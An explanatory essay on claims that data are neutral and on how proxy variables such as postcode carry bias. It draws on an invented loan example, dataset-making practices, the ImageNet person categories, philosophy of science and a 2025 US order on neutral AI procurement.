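# Claims of neutrality in data, and how proxy variables carry bias into datasets

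## What is meant by neutral data, and what is a proxy?

A neutrality claim is a statement or assumption that a dataset, method or system favours no group, value or viewpoint. Banks, employers, universities and courts rely on such claims when they use records about past people to make decisions about new ones. A proxy is a variable that stands in for something else. In a city where people of different races live in different districts, a postcode can stand in for race. A bank that sorts applicants by postcode will then partly sort them by race, even if nobody intends it.

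Organisations commonly delete race or sex from their data and then call the data neutral because of the deletion. Whether it is neutral depends on what information about race or sex the remaining columns carry, and on what "neutral" means. People use the word in at least three senses.

### Eight loans

Here is an invented example: a bank's records of eight past borrowers, four from each of two racial groups, A and B.

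| Borrower | Postcode | Income (thousands) | Group | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 42 | A | Yes |
| 2 | North | 38 | A | Yes |
| 3 | North | 29 | A | Yes |
| 4 | North | 31 | B | Yes |
| 5 | South | 41 | B | Yes |
| 6 | South | 30 | B | No |
| 7 | South | 28 | B | No |
| 8 | South | 33 | A | No |

The table is a dataset, and each row describes one borrower. Postcode and income are features, the recorded variables that a model uses as input. The last column is the label, the recorded outcome that the bank wants to predict for new applicants. Group is a protected attribute, a characteristic that law or ethics restricts as a basis for treating people differently. In American lending, protected attributes include race, sex, age and marital status, according to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*. People chose all of these columns. Ciston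 (2025) stresses in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* that features result from decisions by the people who make and use a dataset.

To build a model, the bank deletes the group column and runs a learning algorithm on the rest. The algorithm tries out formulas and keeps the one whose predictions best match the label, and that formula is the model. A real model may combine hundreds of features, but this one splits the borrowers using only one column. The best split on income gets six of the eight borrowers right. A split on postcode gets seven right, since everyone in the North repaid and three of the four in the South did not. The model's rule is therefore to lend to borrowers in the North and refuse those in the South.

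### Three claims of neutrality

A bank that had to defend this model could make a record claim, a rule claim or a result claim.

The record claim is that the data merely record facts. Google made this claim in 2016, after an image search for "three black teenagers" brought up mugshots while "three white kids" mostly brought up happy children. The company said its results were "a reflection of content from across the web" (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*). The rule claim is that the method treats everyone by the same rule. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes advocates who go further and argue that data mining removes all human bias from decisions. The result claim is that the outcome favours nobody.

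If we take the eight loans at face value, every entry is accurate and the model applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose eight new applicants match the old borrowers exactly. Three of the four in group A get a loan, but only one of the four in group B does. The record claim and the rule claim both hold, but the result claim fails. Repayment doesn't explain the whole gap, because two people in group B would have repaid. One of them, the one who matches borrower 5, has the second-highest income in the table, but the bank refuses that person for living in the South.

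The bank could close the gap by lending to group B applicants in the South who earn 30,000 or more, while still refusing all group A applicants there. Each group would then get three loans, so the result would favour neither group as measured by approval rates. But the bank would have given up its single rule, and borrower 8, who is in group A and earns more than borrower 6, would have a fair complaint.

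The record claim can fail on its own too. Suppose the collections staff wrote "No" against a Southern borrower after one missed payment and allowed a Northern borrower four. The label would then partly record the conduct of the staff, and more of its false defaults would fall on group B. Error in recorded outcomes that differs systematically between groups goes by the name of label bias. The model would carry on applying one rule to everyone. (A lottery would satisfy the rule claim and give both groups equal odds, however bad the records were.)

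According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applications, using admission files from earlier years as training data, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. The British Medical Journal remarked that the program had added no bias of its own and had only reproduced what was there before. The files may have accurately recorded whom the selectors had admitted, but they were not an accurate record of who deserved a place. Anyone who calls data a neutral record therefore has to specify what it records.

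A claim that a system's results favour nobody also needs to specify how that is measured. COMPAS, a system that parts of the US use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, does not take race as an input. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, denied that the system was unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that the two sides mainly disagreed about whether fairness requires equal error rates or scores that mean the same thing for every group. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can meet both standards. The loan model has unequal error rates as well as unequal approval rates, since it lends to all three people in group A who would repay but only one of the two in group B.

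### Three kinds of proxy

An input proxy is a feature, or a set of features, that carries information about a protected attribute. Postcode is one in the loan table. Guessing "A" for every Northerner and "B" for every Southerner gets six of the eight right, while tossing a coin would get four on average. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, where the information lies in the combination of sites.

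In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) defines a feature's capacity as how accurately it can recreate the protected attribute, and treats it as a matter of degree. This fits the warning in the textbook chapter *Classification* that features don't divide cleanly into "neutral" and "sensitive" ones. Tschantz also separates capacity from use. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes an association in a population, while "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes how one model works. If the bank's algorithm had used income instead, postcode would have had the same capacity, but the model would not have used it.

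Some writers want more than a correlation before they will say "proxy". Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts their definitions into statistical, explanatory and intentional ones, and finds cases that each of the first two gets wrong:

- **Statistical.** The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz count a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of its link with the protected attribute. Membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease passes that test in life insurance. Postcode in lending fails it, because postcode also tracks wealth and income, which predict repayment whatever the borrower's race.
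- **Explanatory.** A definition that looks for past discrimination behind the correlation catches postcode and probably misses the Facebook group.
- **Intentional.** In US constitutional law, neither counts unless somebody chose it in order to pick out the group.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) notes that the intentional sense is also the older one in American usage; worry about unintended proxies grew with the use of algorithms to make decisions. The broad definition, any feature that carries the information, is the most useful for searching a dataset because it doesn't require deciding whether anyone is to blame. But many columns meet it, and Tschantz concedes that an auditor could use it to go "proxy fishing."

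An outcome proxy is a label that stands in for something harder to measure. Tschantz describes a parole board that wants to know which prisoners will reoffend. No accurate record of reoffending exists, because police don't catch every reoffender and some convictions are mistaken, so the board uses reconviction within five years instead. The bank's "Repaid?" column becomes an outcome proxy when someone uses it to measure prudence or honesty.

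This usage is close to an older statistical sense of the word, a stand-in for something hard to observe. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) illustrates that sense with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US case in which a company required a high-school diploma as a sign of competence for higher positions. The diploma had little to do with competence in those jobs, and the requirement discriminated against black employees. A diploma requirement is a selection rule rather than a label, but it has the same weakness of substituting a convenient measure for the thing that matters.

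Auditors also use "proxy" to mean an estimate of a person's group when nobody recorded it. Lenders often hold no data on race, so anyone checking their decisions for racial gaps has to guess it from other information, which is standard practice in finance. These guesses can make the measured gap badly wrong. Suppose an auditor of the loan model guesses group from postcode, and the guess is wrong for one person in four. Everyone in the guessed group A gets a loan and nobody in the guessed group B does, so the measured gap is 100 percentage points, while the true gap is 50. If the auditor used a different method with the same error rate, but its mistakes fell at random within each group, the measured gap would be 25 points in a large population with the same proportions.

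*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) proves that an uncorrected measurement of this kind can be off by an amount proportional to the estimator's errors and to the true gap, and proposes a way to correct it. Without a correction, an organisation can wrongly conclude that it is being fair.

### Fairness through unawareness

Fairness through unawareness is the practice of deleting the protected attribute and treating the result as fair. The bank did this when it dropped the group column. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes this as the first idea that comes to mind. Formally, the prediction takes only the features X as input, not the sensitive attributes Z. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of an employer omitting gender and ethnicity from résumés.

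Removing a protected attribute such as race from a dataset is appealing because a clerk who does not know an applicant's race cannot hold it against them. Anonymous marking of exams rests on the same reasoning. The Stanford course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls this reasoning a "folk theory" and notes that the removal is easy to check, since an inspector only has to look at the feature list. Removal also prevents some open discrimination, because a bank that does not know which group each applicant belongs to cannot openly set different income thresholds for groups A and B.

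Unawareness largely secures the rule claim but not the result claim, because the other features may still hold the deleted information, a condition researchers call redundant encoding. Tschantz reports that, for this reason, few researchers favour the approach, though *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* notes that some have argued for it in particular settings.

American law has two terms that draw roughly the same distinction, and Gillis and Spiess (2019) apply both to automated credit pricing in *Big Data and Discrimination*. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. A bank would commit it by explicitly refusing group B, or by picking the postcode rule in order to keep group B out.

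Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face affects groups unequally without justification, whatever the intent. The bank's postcode rule may be an example, depending on whether the bank had a business reason for it and whether a less discriminatory rule would have served the same purpose.

These definitions do not describe how the law is currently enforced. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as other federal agencies had. In October, two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer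 Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund.

Belief in neutrality also affects whether people look for proxies. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022), a 2020 paper about a standard summary of a dataset's contents and known problems, argues that people can fail to question whether technical systems are biased because they assume the systems are neutral, and sometimes also because the systems are opaque. The paper gives this as a reason for the project, citing earlier work by Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen, but does not test it.

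The loan table still makes it plausible. Someone who believes that the bank's data merely record facts will read the postcode column as geography and see no reason to compare it with race. If the bank has also deleted the group column, nobody can make that comparison, or work out that group A got three loans and group B got one, without guessing who belongs to which group.

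## Which choices go into making a dataset?

Someone chose every column in the bank's table of eight loans, and makers of larger datasets make many more decisions. They decide on a purpose, find a source, draw a sample, choose categories, have people label each item with those categories (annotation), clean the result and release it. A different choice at any of these steps would change who gains and who loses.

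### From purpose to release

A dataset's purpose determines what counts as a right answer. In 2020 the organisers of GermEval, a contest for German-language software, asked entrants to reproduce a ranking of students by IQ scores and grades, using only short texts that the students had written. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, object that the organisers assumed both that such texts contain enough information to predict IQ and that IQ is worth measuring. The organisers could have set a task that the texts plainly support, such as judging whether an answer fits its question. The task they chose gave researchers a problem to compete on, but it could harm students if a school ever used the winning program to sort applicants.

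Most makers of image datasets take their images from the web, which offers a vast supply at little cost. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) describes a team that wanted photographs of faces before and after plastic surgery. Patients were unwilling to share them for privacy reasons, so the team took such pictures from the web instead. The paper also describes CAFE, a set of photographs of children's facial expressions, whose makers asked the parents for consent and put the project through ethics review. This took longer, but it gave the families a say that the surgery patients were denied.

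Sampling choices often depend on money. The makers of IKEA Assembly, a collection of videos of people putting furniture together, wanted a balance of men and women but ended up with too many men. In *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) quote one of the makers, who was short of time and funds: "we collected all of the data rather than go for gender diversity." The team could have discarded some of the men's videos or paid to film more women. Keeping everything added no cost, but models trained on the videos may be less accurate for women.

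The choice of categories can build a theory into the data. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen critique JAFFE, a 1998 set of photographs of ten Japanese women, whose makers sorted every picture into one of six emotions or "neutral". The women were acting on request, so an accurate label for one of the pictures would be "woman imitating anger", but the makers labeled it "anger". The shorter label gives programmers a simple target, but it harms anyone whom an employer or a police force later judges by a facial expression that doesn't match the feeling.

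Annotators disagree, so makers also have to decide how many must agree before a label counts. Paullada and colleagues report that when another team followed the original procedure to rebuild part of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures, different thresholds for agreement produced vastly different datasets. A strict threshold can favour stereotypes. Most of ImageNet's pictures of "Bahamian" people showed traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, ImageNet's own makers (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) blame search engines for returning the most distinctive pictures and annotators for agreeing only on those. Makers can also pick annotators who know the subject. Scheuerman and colleagues cite a study in which people familiar with gang activity labelled Twitter posts quite differently from people who were not.

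Cleaning means deleting whatever the makers consider faulty. If our bank deleted every past borrower with a blank income field, it would probably lose many people with irregular earnings, and its model would learn little about them. It could instead keep the rows and mark the income as missing. Some makers try to avoid such judgments by adopting someone else's, but that is also a decision. A creator of C4, a large collection of web text, told Orr and Crawford that the team filtered it with a ready-made list of obscene words, and left the list unedited because changing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into it.

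The makers of a photograph collection can release copies of the pictures or only a list of links. Lawyers made some of Orr and Crawford's interviewees publish links, so that people could still withdraw a picture by taking it offline. But a researcher who repeats an experiment a few years later may then find part of the data gone. Releasing copies avoids this problem, but people can't withdraw their pictures.

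### Reading the papers and asking the makers

Scheuerman and colleagues studied 113 computer vision datasets, from a list of 487 they had compiled, to find out which choices are normal. They included the 13 datasets with more than 4,000 citations each and a sample of 100 spread across face, body and other tasks. The datasets date from 1994 to 2020. The team used 95 variables to code what the makers had documented, and examined how the makers justified their work. They counted the main ImageNet papers separately, so the study covers 114 publications.

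| What the makers reported | Publications |
|---|---|
| Who the annotators were demographically, where people did the annotating | 5 of 63 |
| Whether the annotators received pay | 4 of 63 |
| An ethics review, where the data included people | 5 of 100 |
| The social makeup of the people in the data | 41 of 100 |
| A permanent identifier for the dataset | 3 of 114 |

From these counts and from the makers' language, Scheuerman and colleagues concluded that the field favours four values and neglects four others:

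- efficiency (fast, cheap collection) over care for the people who appear in the data or label it;
- universality (one dataset for every use) over contextuality (a dataset fitted to a particular place or task);
- impartiality over positionality, which means an account of who the makers and annotators are and how that shapes their judgments;
- model work, the design of algorithms, over data work.

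Impartiality comes closest to a claim of neutrality, but dataset makers disagreed about what it required. The PASCAL VOC team called its set of personal photographs very "unbiased" because nobody had taken them with object recognition in mind. The VAIS team avoided web images for its set of ship pictures because people tend to upload the attractive ones. Each team removed one kind of selection, but the PASCAL set still depended on who takes photographs and what they photograph.

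The counts are better supported than the conclusion about values. Researchers may have asked for consent without mentioning it in their paper. One author did most of the coding, and the team chose not to calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders. All three authors worked at Google, and they acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently.

Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators between July and September 2022 for a research project called Knowing Machines, starting from the most cited datasets. One interviewee, Zamir, said that authors who admit limitations get rejected more often, because reviewers copy the admissions into their reviews. So some makers may leave out the flaws in their data because admitting them hurts their chances of publication, not because they don't care.

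Four themes came up in all the interviews: pressure for scale, shortage of resources, reliance on shortcuts, and doubt about who is accountable. These problems reinforce one another. A creator of C4 said that at some point a dataset "becomes too large to audit". Teams short of time then rely on other people's checks. A creator of TweetEval, which combines existing Twitter datasets, said the team hadn't looked for biases because most of the datasets were already published. Creators mostly assigned responsibility for harm to their lawyers or to the users. McAuley, who made a widely used set of Amazon reviews, called consent and privacy "real concerns" but admitted to not having thought much about them.

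McAuley also said that the reviews were not "ground truth data" but a "big noisy mess", so at least some makers do not believe the record claim about their own work. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation of how the claim takes hold anyway. It argues that once a dataset is established, researchers forget the conditions in which somebody made it and treat it as a neutral scientific object. The paper proposed a research programme and did not test this explanation, but the TweetEval team's trust in publication fits it well.

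Paullada and colleagues cover a wider range of data, reviewing published studies of both image and language datasets, though a review can't show how common a practice is. They also link careless collection to false confidence. In one case they cite, a model appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied partly on marks specific to each hospital. Because of where the dataset's makers got the images, these marks were a proxy for the disease, and the model's test scores did not reveal this.

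Scheuerman's percentages describe datasets created up to 2020. Later studies use interviews and observation. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) draws on interviews with people who set out to make fair datasets, each of whom could define "fair" for themselves. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 practitioners about the data they use to try to provoke harmful output from language models. The researchers chose interviews because observation alone often misses the assumptions behind a dataset. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl combines interviews with fieldwork in computer vision laboratories, following scientists as they build benchmarks, the datasets used to compare models. Private datasets remain the hardest to study. Most of the company employees Orr and Crawford approached were reluctant to talk, and the 2024 study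 recruited first among people who had created public datasets.

### The "person" categories of ImageNet

ImageNet's makers set out to illustrate the nouns in English. They took their list from WordNet, a database of words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985, and typed each noun into image search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, then checked whether each picture matched its noun. In 2009 the makers removed any entry that WordNet's definitions marked as a slur or derogatory. The full collection still had 2,832 categories of people.

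A dictionary has good reason to include "loser", since English speakers use the word, but an image dataset with the same entry has to apply that label to a photograph of a person. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) makes the general point that a dataset inherits the limitations and unquestioned assumptions of any taxonomy it borrows.

Crawford and Paglen found photographs in ImageNet of a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", a young man drinking beer under "alcoholic", and a woman asleep on a plane under "snob". Other categories were racist or misogynistic slurs. ImageNet's makers had collected the photographs through search engines without asking the people in them. Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on only the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and see how the model labelled it.

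ImageNet Roulette showed what a model learns from those labels, but not that commercial products had learned them. Most research used a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The objection about consent still applies to the subset, because many of its other pictures include people.

Paullada and colleagues present the later clean-up as a response to Crawford and Paglen, but by the makers' own dates it began before the press coverage of Roulette in September 2019. Yang and colleagues say that their project began in September 2018 and that they blocked downloads of the full collection in January 2019. Criticism may still have sped up the work.

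The clean-up had two stages. First, twelve graduate students from four countries flagged every category that might offend, which came to 1,593. The Art Newspaper (2019) gave the breakdown: 438 were offensive in any context, and 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning that they could offend if misapplied, as labels for religion or sexual orientation can. Second, Mechanical Turk workers rated how easily each remaining word calls up a mental image, since nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is, say, a philanthropist. Only 158 categories passed both tests. The makers released the reduced version in 2021, with about a million fewer pictures. (ImageNet (2021) put the number of deleted categories at 2,702; Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, count 2,674, which is the figure that leaves 158.)

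Luccioni and Crawford examined the pictures that were left and found that 25,593 from deleted categories were still in the collection under other labels. Every picture labelled "rapper" showed a Black man. The label "stranger" had also been kept, although being a stranger is a relation between two people, which a photograph of one person can't show. Luccioni and Crawford also criticize the makers for never defining "safe". That is a little harsh, because Yang and colleagues told the students what to flag and warned that even a safe label might not be one that anyone can usefully or ethically infer from a picture. But keeping labels like "stranger" fits poorly with that warning.

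Developers kept training models on the original ImageNet data after a cleaned version was released. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 ImageNet-trained models in a large public library and found that, of the 20 that dated from after the clean-up, only one used the cleaned data. The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, another collection with categories from WordNet, had gone further and withdrawn it after critics found slurs in it.

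The dataset's makers also blurred the faces in the 1,000-category subset and found that models trained or tested on the blurred images lost very little accuracy. In this case, care conflicted little with efficiency. The faces had hardly been needed for recognising objects, yet researchers had been using them for a decade without consent.

### Bias or power?

Yang and colleagues also labelled 13,900 of the pictures by skin colour, gender and age, and planned a tool that would let users balance the groups within a category such as "programmer". This approach treats the problem as bias, a skew that one can measure and reduce. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022) argue that "bias" is too narrow a term for what goes wrong.

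Miceli and colleagues open with Facebook's rule that users must go by their real names. In 2015 the company's software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans and cancelled their accounts. One explanation is bias: the training data contained too few Indigenous names, and the remedy is to add more. Miceli and colleagues say this isn't wrong but leaves out who gets to decide what a real name is, and whether Facebook needs such a rule at all.

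They make a similar point about annotators. Much research treats annotators' personal opinions as a source of error and looks for ways to restrain them. But these workers are often poorly paid, live in countries such as Venezuela, and risk being banned from the platform if they don't follow managers' and clients' instructions for labeling data. Any point of view in the labels is therefore largely the client's, and researchers who study only the workers' prejudices will miss it.

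Both examples reflect an objection to the usual definition of data bias as "a systematic distortion in the data" that can be measured against a reference sample. Miceli and colleagues say that calling bias a distortion assumes there is an absolute truth to distort. They hold that no data are neutral and conclude that data always remain biased.

The reply is that correcting bias depends on measuring it. Yang and colleagues had already written that nobody could study how skewed pictures affect models without first labelling who is in them. Measurement requires a stated standard, not an absolute truth. The collections staff, for example, were quicker to record a default in the South than in the North. An auditor with the payment ledger can apply one rule to everybody, count the entries that change, and check next year whether the gap has closed. If every dataset is called biased, the word can't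 distinguish the uneven records from the corrected ones, and that difference matters to the borrowers in the South.

Miceli and colleagues grant that removing bias sometimes reduces harm, and they are right that somebody has to choose the standard. In their strongest example, the measurement is sound and the fix would work. They cite tests of commercial programs that guess gender from faces, in which darker-skinned women were up to 44 times as likely as lighter-skinned men to be misclassified. More photographs of dark-skinned women would probably lower that figure. The same photographs could also help police track people they already watch too closely, and the error rate is irrelevant to whether police should track them.

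## Can data or technical work be neutral at all?

Others share Miceli and colleagues' view that no data are neutral. In *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) argue that every dataset about people follows some world-view, and that choosing data for a model is therefore a political act. Several arguments lead to this conclusion, but some prove less than their supporters claim.

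### Knowledge from somewhere

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), the historian of science Donna Haraway argued that people always know things from a particular body and a particular place in society. Haraway's name for pretending otherwise is the "God trick": claiming to see everything while standing nowhere. Waseem, Lulz and colleagues (2021), in *Disembodied Machine Learning*, apply the idea to the data behind language software. Their argument runs roughly like this:

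1. The people who make a dataset observe and classify from some social position.
2. Each position makes some things easy to see and hides others.
3. Nobody can occupy every position at once, or none.
4. So every dataset gives a partial view, and anyone who presents it as a view from nowhere conceals whose view it is.

Waseem and colleagues discuss a dataset of offensive posts in which annotators marked almost every use of the n-word as offensive. Black Americans also use the word among themselves in ways that are not abusive, and annotators who know it only as a slur will miss this. A filter trained on these labels would delete ordinary conversation. The researchers find the same problem in grammar, where the standard list of English word classes fits slang less well than the kind of English linguists had in mind when they drew it up.

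The second premise matters more for some kinds of data than for others. People's social position strongly affects whether they see a post as abusive, but hardly affects what date they record for a payment. Someone still chose to record payment dates and not, say, the reasons people missed payments. The argument therefore shows that every dataset is selective, but not that every entry is biased.

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway also rejects relativism, the view that all positions are equally good, arguing that treating them alike is another way of not admitting to one's own. In *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism*, McQuillan similarly recommends standpoint theory, a related family of feminist views about knowledge, because it opposes the "view from nowhere" without giving up empirical methods.

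### The cost of being wrong

The argument from inductive risk doesn't depend on who the observer is. Richard Rudner put it forward in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

1. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
2. So anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough.
3. How much is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a question of values.
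5. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, so scientists make value judgements as scientists.

Rudner pointed out that we want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

The same thing happens whenever somebody turns a score into a label. Suppose our bank receives 1,000 loan applications, of which 50 are fraudulent. A program scores each one for suspicion, and the bank writes "fraud" in its records for everyone above a threshold. These figures are invented:

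| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest applicants marked "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 20 | 19 |
| Low | 45 | 5 | 95 |

The low threshold catches 15 more frauds but also labels 76 more honest applicants as fraudulent. It is the better choice only if missing a fraud is more than about five times as bad as accusing an honest applicant (76 divided by 15). The bank cannot learn from the data whether it is. Its shareholders and its honest applicants would probably disagree. The bank's records will reflect whichever answer it adopts, and the next analyst may read "fraud" in them as a plain fact.

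In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to cover the making of data as well as the testing of hypotheses. In one of Douglas's cases, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. An expert who is unsure about a slide has to lean one way or the other. Leaning towards "tumour" tends to produce stricter regulation, while leaning the other way tends to leave people more exposed to dioxin.

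In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. The bank's analyst would then write "35% likely to be fraud" and leave the threshold to the managers. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on 35% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 35%. Strictly speaking, Rudner is right. But Jeffrey's advice still improves the records, because a column of scores lets two users with different values each apply their own threshold, instead of both having to accept the one used to label cases "fraud" or "not fraud".

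### Leaving things as they are

A third argument concerns organisations that say they are merely not interfering.

1. Groups start from unequal positions, partly because of past unfair treatment.
2. An organisation could narrow the gap or leave it alone.
3. Leaving it alone predictably keeps the advantage with the group that is already ahead.
4. An organisation that picks one of two available options has made a choice.
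5. So leaving the gap alone is a choice that favours the group ahead.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that taking no position on a dispute implicitly favours the stronger side, as when a country's neutrality in a war helps the more powerful nation.

The first four premises establish that inaction is a choice with unequal effects, but a choice can have unequal effects without taking sides. A football referee who ignores the score is impartial even though the stronger team usually wins. But if the referee learns at half-time that one team began with two goals it never scored, refusing to correct the score would no longer be impartial. The dispute is therefore mostly about the first premise, particularly how much of today's gap comes from unfair treatment. That is partly a factual question, and people who answer it differently will disagree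 about whether leaving things alone is neutral, even if they accept the rest of the argument.

### The case for neutrality as an aim

Defenders of neutrality can accept most of this. They usually defend the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values may guide what scientists study and how people use the results, but should not influence how scientists assess the evidence. This ideal can still be worth pursuing even if nobody fully meets it, just as a kitchen scale that is off by a gram is more useful than one that is off by a hundred.

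The philosopher Hugh Lacey, in *Is Science Value Free?* (1999), separates impartiality from neutrality. Someone is impartial if they accept a claim only because the evidence supports it. A body of results is neutral if it is about equally useful to people with different values. People can accept results impartially even when the results aren't neutral. For example, an honest study of smoking helps health campaigners more than it helps tobacco companies, but that is no reason to doubt its findings.

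Some of the quarrel over COMPAS, the reoffending score, comes from running the two together. In the figures that Leavy and colleagues use, 63% of the black defendants whom COMPAS had labelled high-risk went on to reoffend, and so did 59% of the white ones. The label meant nearly the same thing for both groups, which is one mark of an impartial assessment. ProPublica's complaint was about unequal effects: among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of the black ones high-risk and only 23% of the white ones. (Leavy and colleagues print 47% and 24%, because of a mistake in addition and another in rounding.)

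Defenders can also point to public rules that rivals can check. Suppose the bank announces that a loan is in default once a payment is 90 days late. A borrowers' association may think 90 days is too harsh, but it will find the same defaults in the ledger as the bank. The choice of 90 days reflects values, but outsiders can check whether the staff follow the rule.

Neutrality can have value even if it is never complete. The 90-day rule would help the Southern borrowers even though plenty of other choices would remain in the data. The political philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Fisher and colleagues quote, wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree." Waseem and colleagues argue that the quest for bias-free machine learning is redundant because methods for removing bias correct only a fraction of it, but removing that fraction can still be well worth the effort.

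Two other objections are stronger. The first is that neutrality can be measured in more than one way in cases like COMPAS, so nobody can call one version "more neutral" without saying in what respect. The second, from Waseem and colleagues, is that calling a system objective can itself do harm, because it presents a dominant group's view as plain fact and discourages people from asking whose view it is. This is a good reason to be careful about claiming neutrality, but it isn't an argument against trying to get closer to it.

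### If every view is partial, what is wrong with bias?

Critics of neutrality face a problem that the philosopher Louise Antony named the bias paradox in *Quine as Feminist* (1993). Feminist critics of science complained that much of it was biased towards men, and many also held that impartiality is impossible. But if everybody is biased, male bias is just one bias among others, and it is hard to say what is wrong with it. The complaint seems to need the standard of impartiality that many of these critics rejected. Anyone who says that all data are biased faces the same difficulty in calling a bank's data bad because they are biased.

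Antony's solution was to stop treating bias as bad in itself, because people could not learn anything without some bias. A child who gave equal weight to every possible grammar would never learn to speak, and a program with no built-in preference among formulas could never use eight past loans to predict the ninth. A bias is good or bad depending on whether it leads towards the truth or away from it, which we have to find out by investigation. On this view, the fault in the collections staff's records is that they misstate who failed to pay, which anyone can check against the ledger.

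This works well when there is a truth to check against. It helps less with questions such as whether ImageNet should have had a category for "loser", where the complaint is that the label is insulting as well as possibly inaccurate.

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1992), Sandra Harding replied by asking for more objectivity. Harding thought the usual standard was too weak, because scientists check one another's work for errors but seldom notice assumptions they all share. "Strong objectivity" requires scientists to examine the researchers as critically as the evidence: who they are, what they take for granted and why they found the question worth asking. Harding also advised starting research from the lives of people whom existing arrangements disadvantage, since they are more likely to notice what others overlook.

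For the offensive posts, Harding's advice would mean asking black speakers how they use the n-word before writing the annotators' instructions. The new labels would still come from particular people, but they would better reflect how the word is used, so the dataset's makers could call them an improvement without claiming to be neutral. The weak point is the claim that disadvantaged people see more, which is plausible for the n-word but not guaranteed for every subject. Members of a disadvantaged group also disagree with each other, so somebody has to decide whom to ask. Harding's advice is easiest to defend as a way of finding possible errors that a dataset's makers would miss, which can then be checked against the evidence.

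### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has made neutrality a requirement for the AI it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't skew answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

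Among the examples of what the order is meant to prevent is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Those pictures were clearly inaccurate. But the order's description of DEI also covers the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. How far systemic racism explains a given gap is an empirical question. A model that truthfully reported the research could meet the first principle but, depending on the findings, appear to breach the second. The order names no dogma from any other part of the political spectrum.

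In practice, the second principle requires less than neutrality. The order directs that vendors be allowed to satisfy it by disclosing their ideological judgements, for instance by handing over the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. A company can disclose the slant it knows about, even though nobody can build a model with no slant at all.

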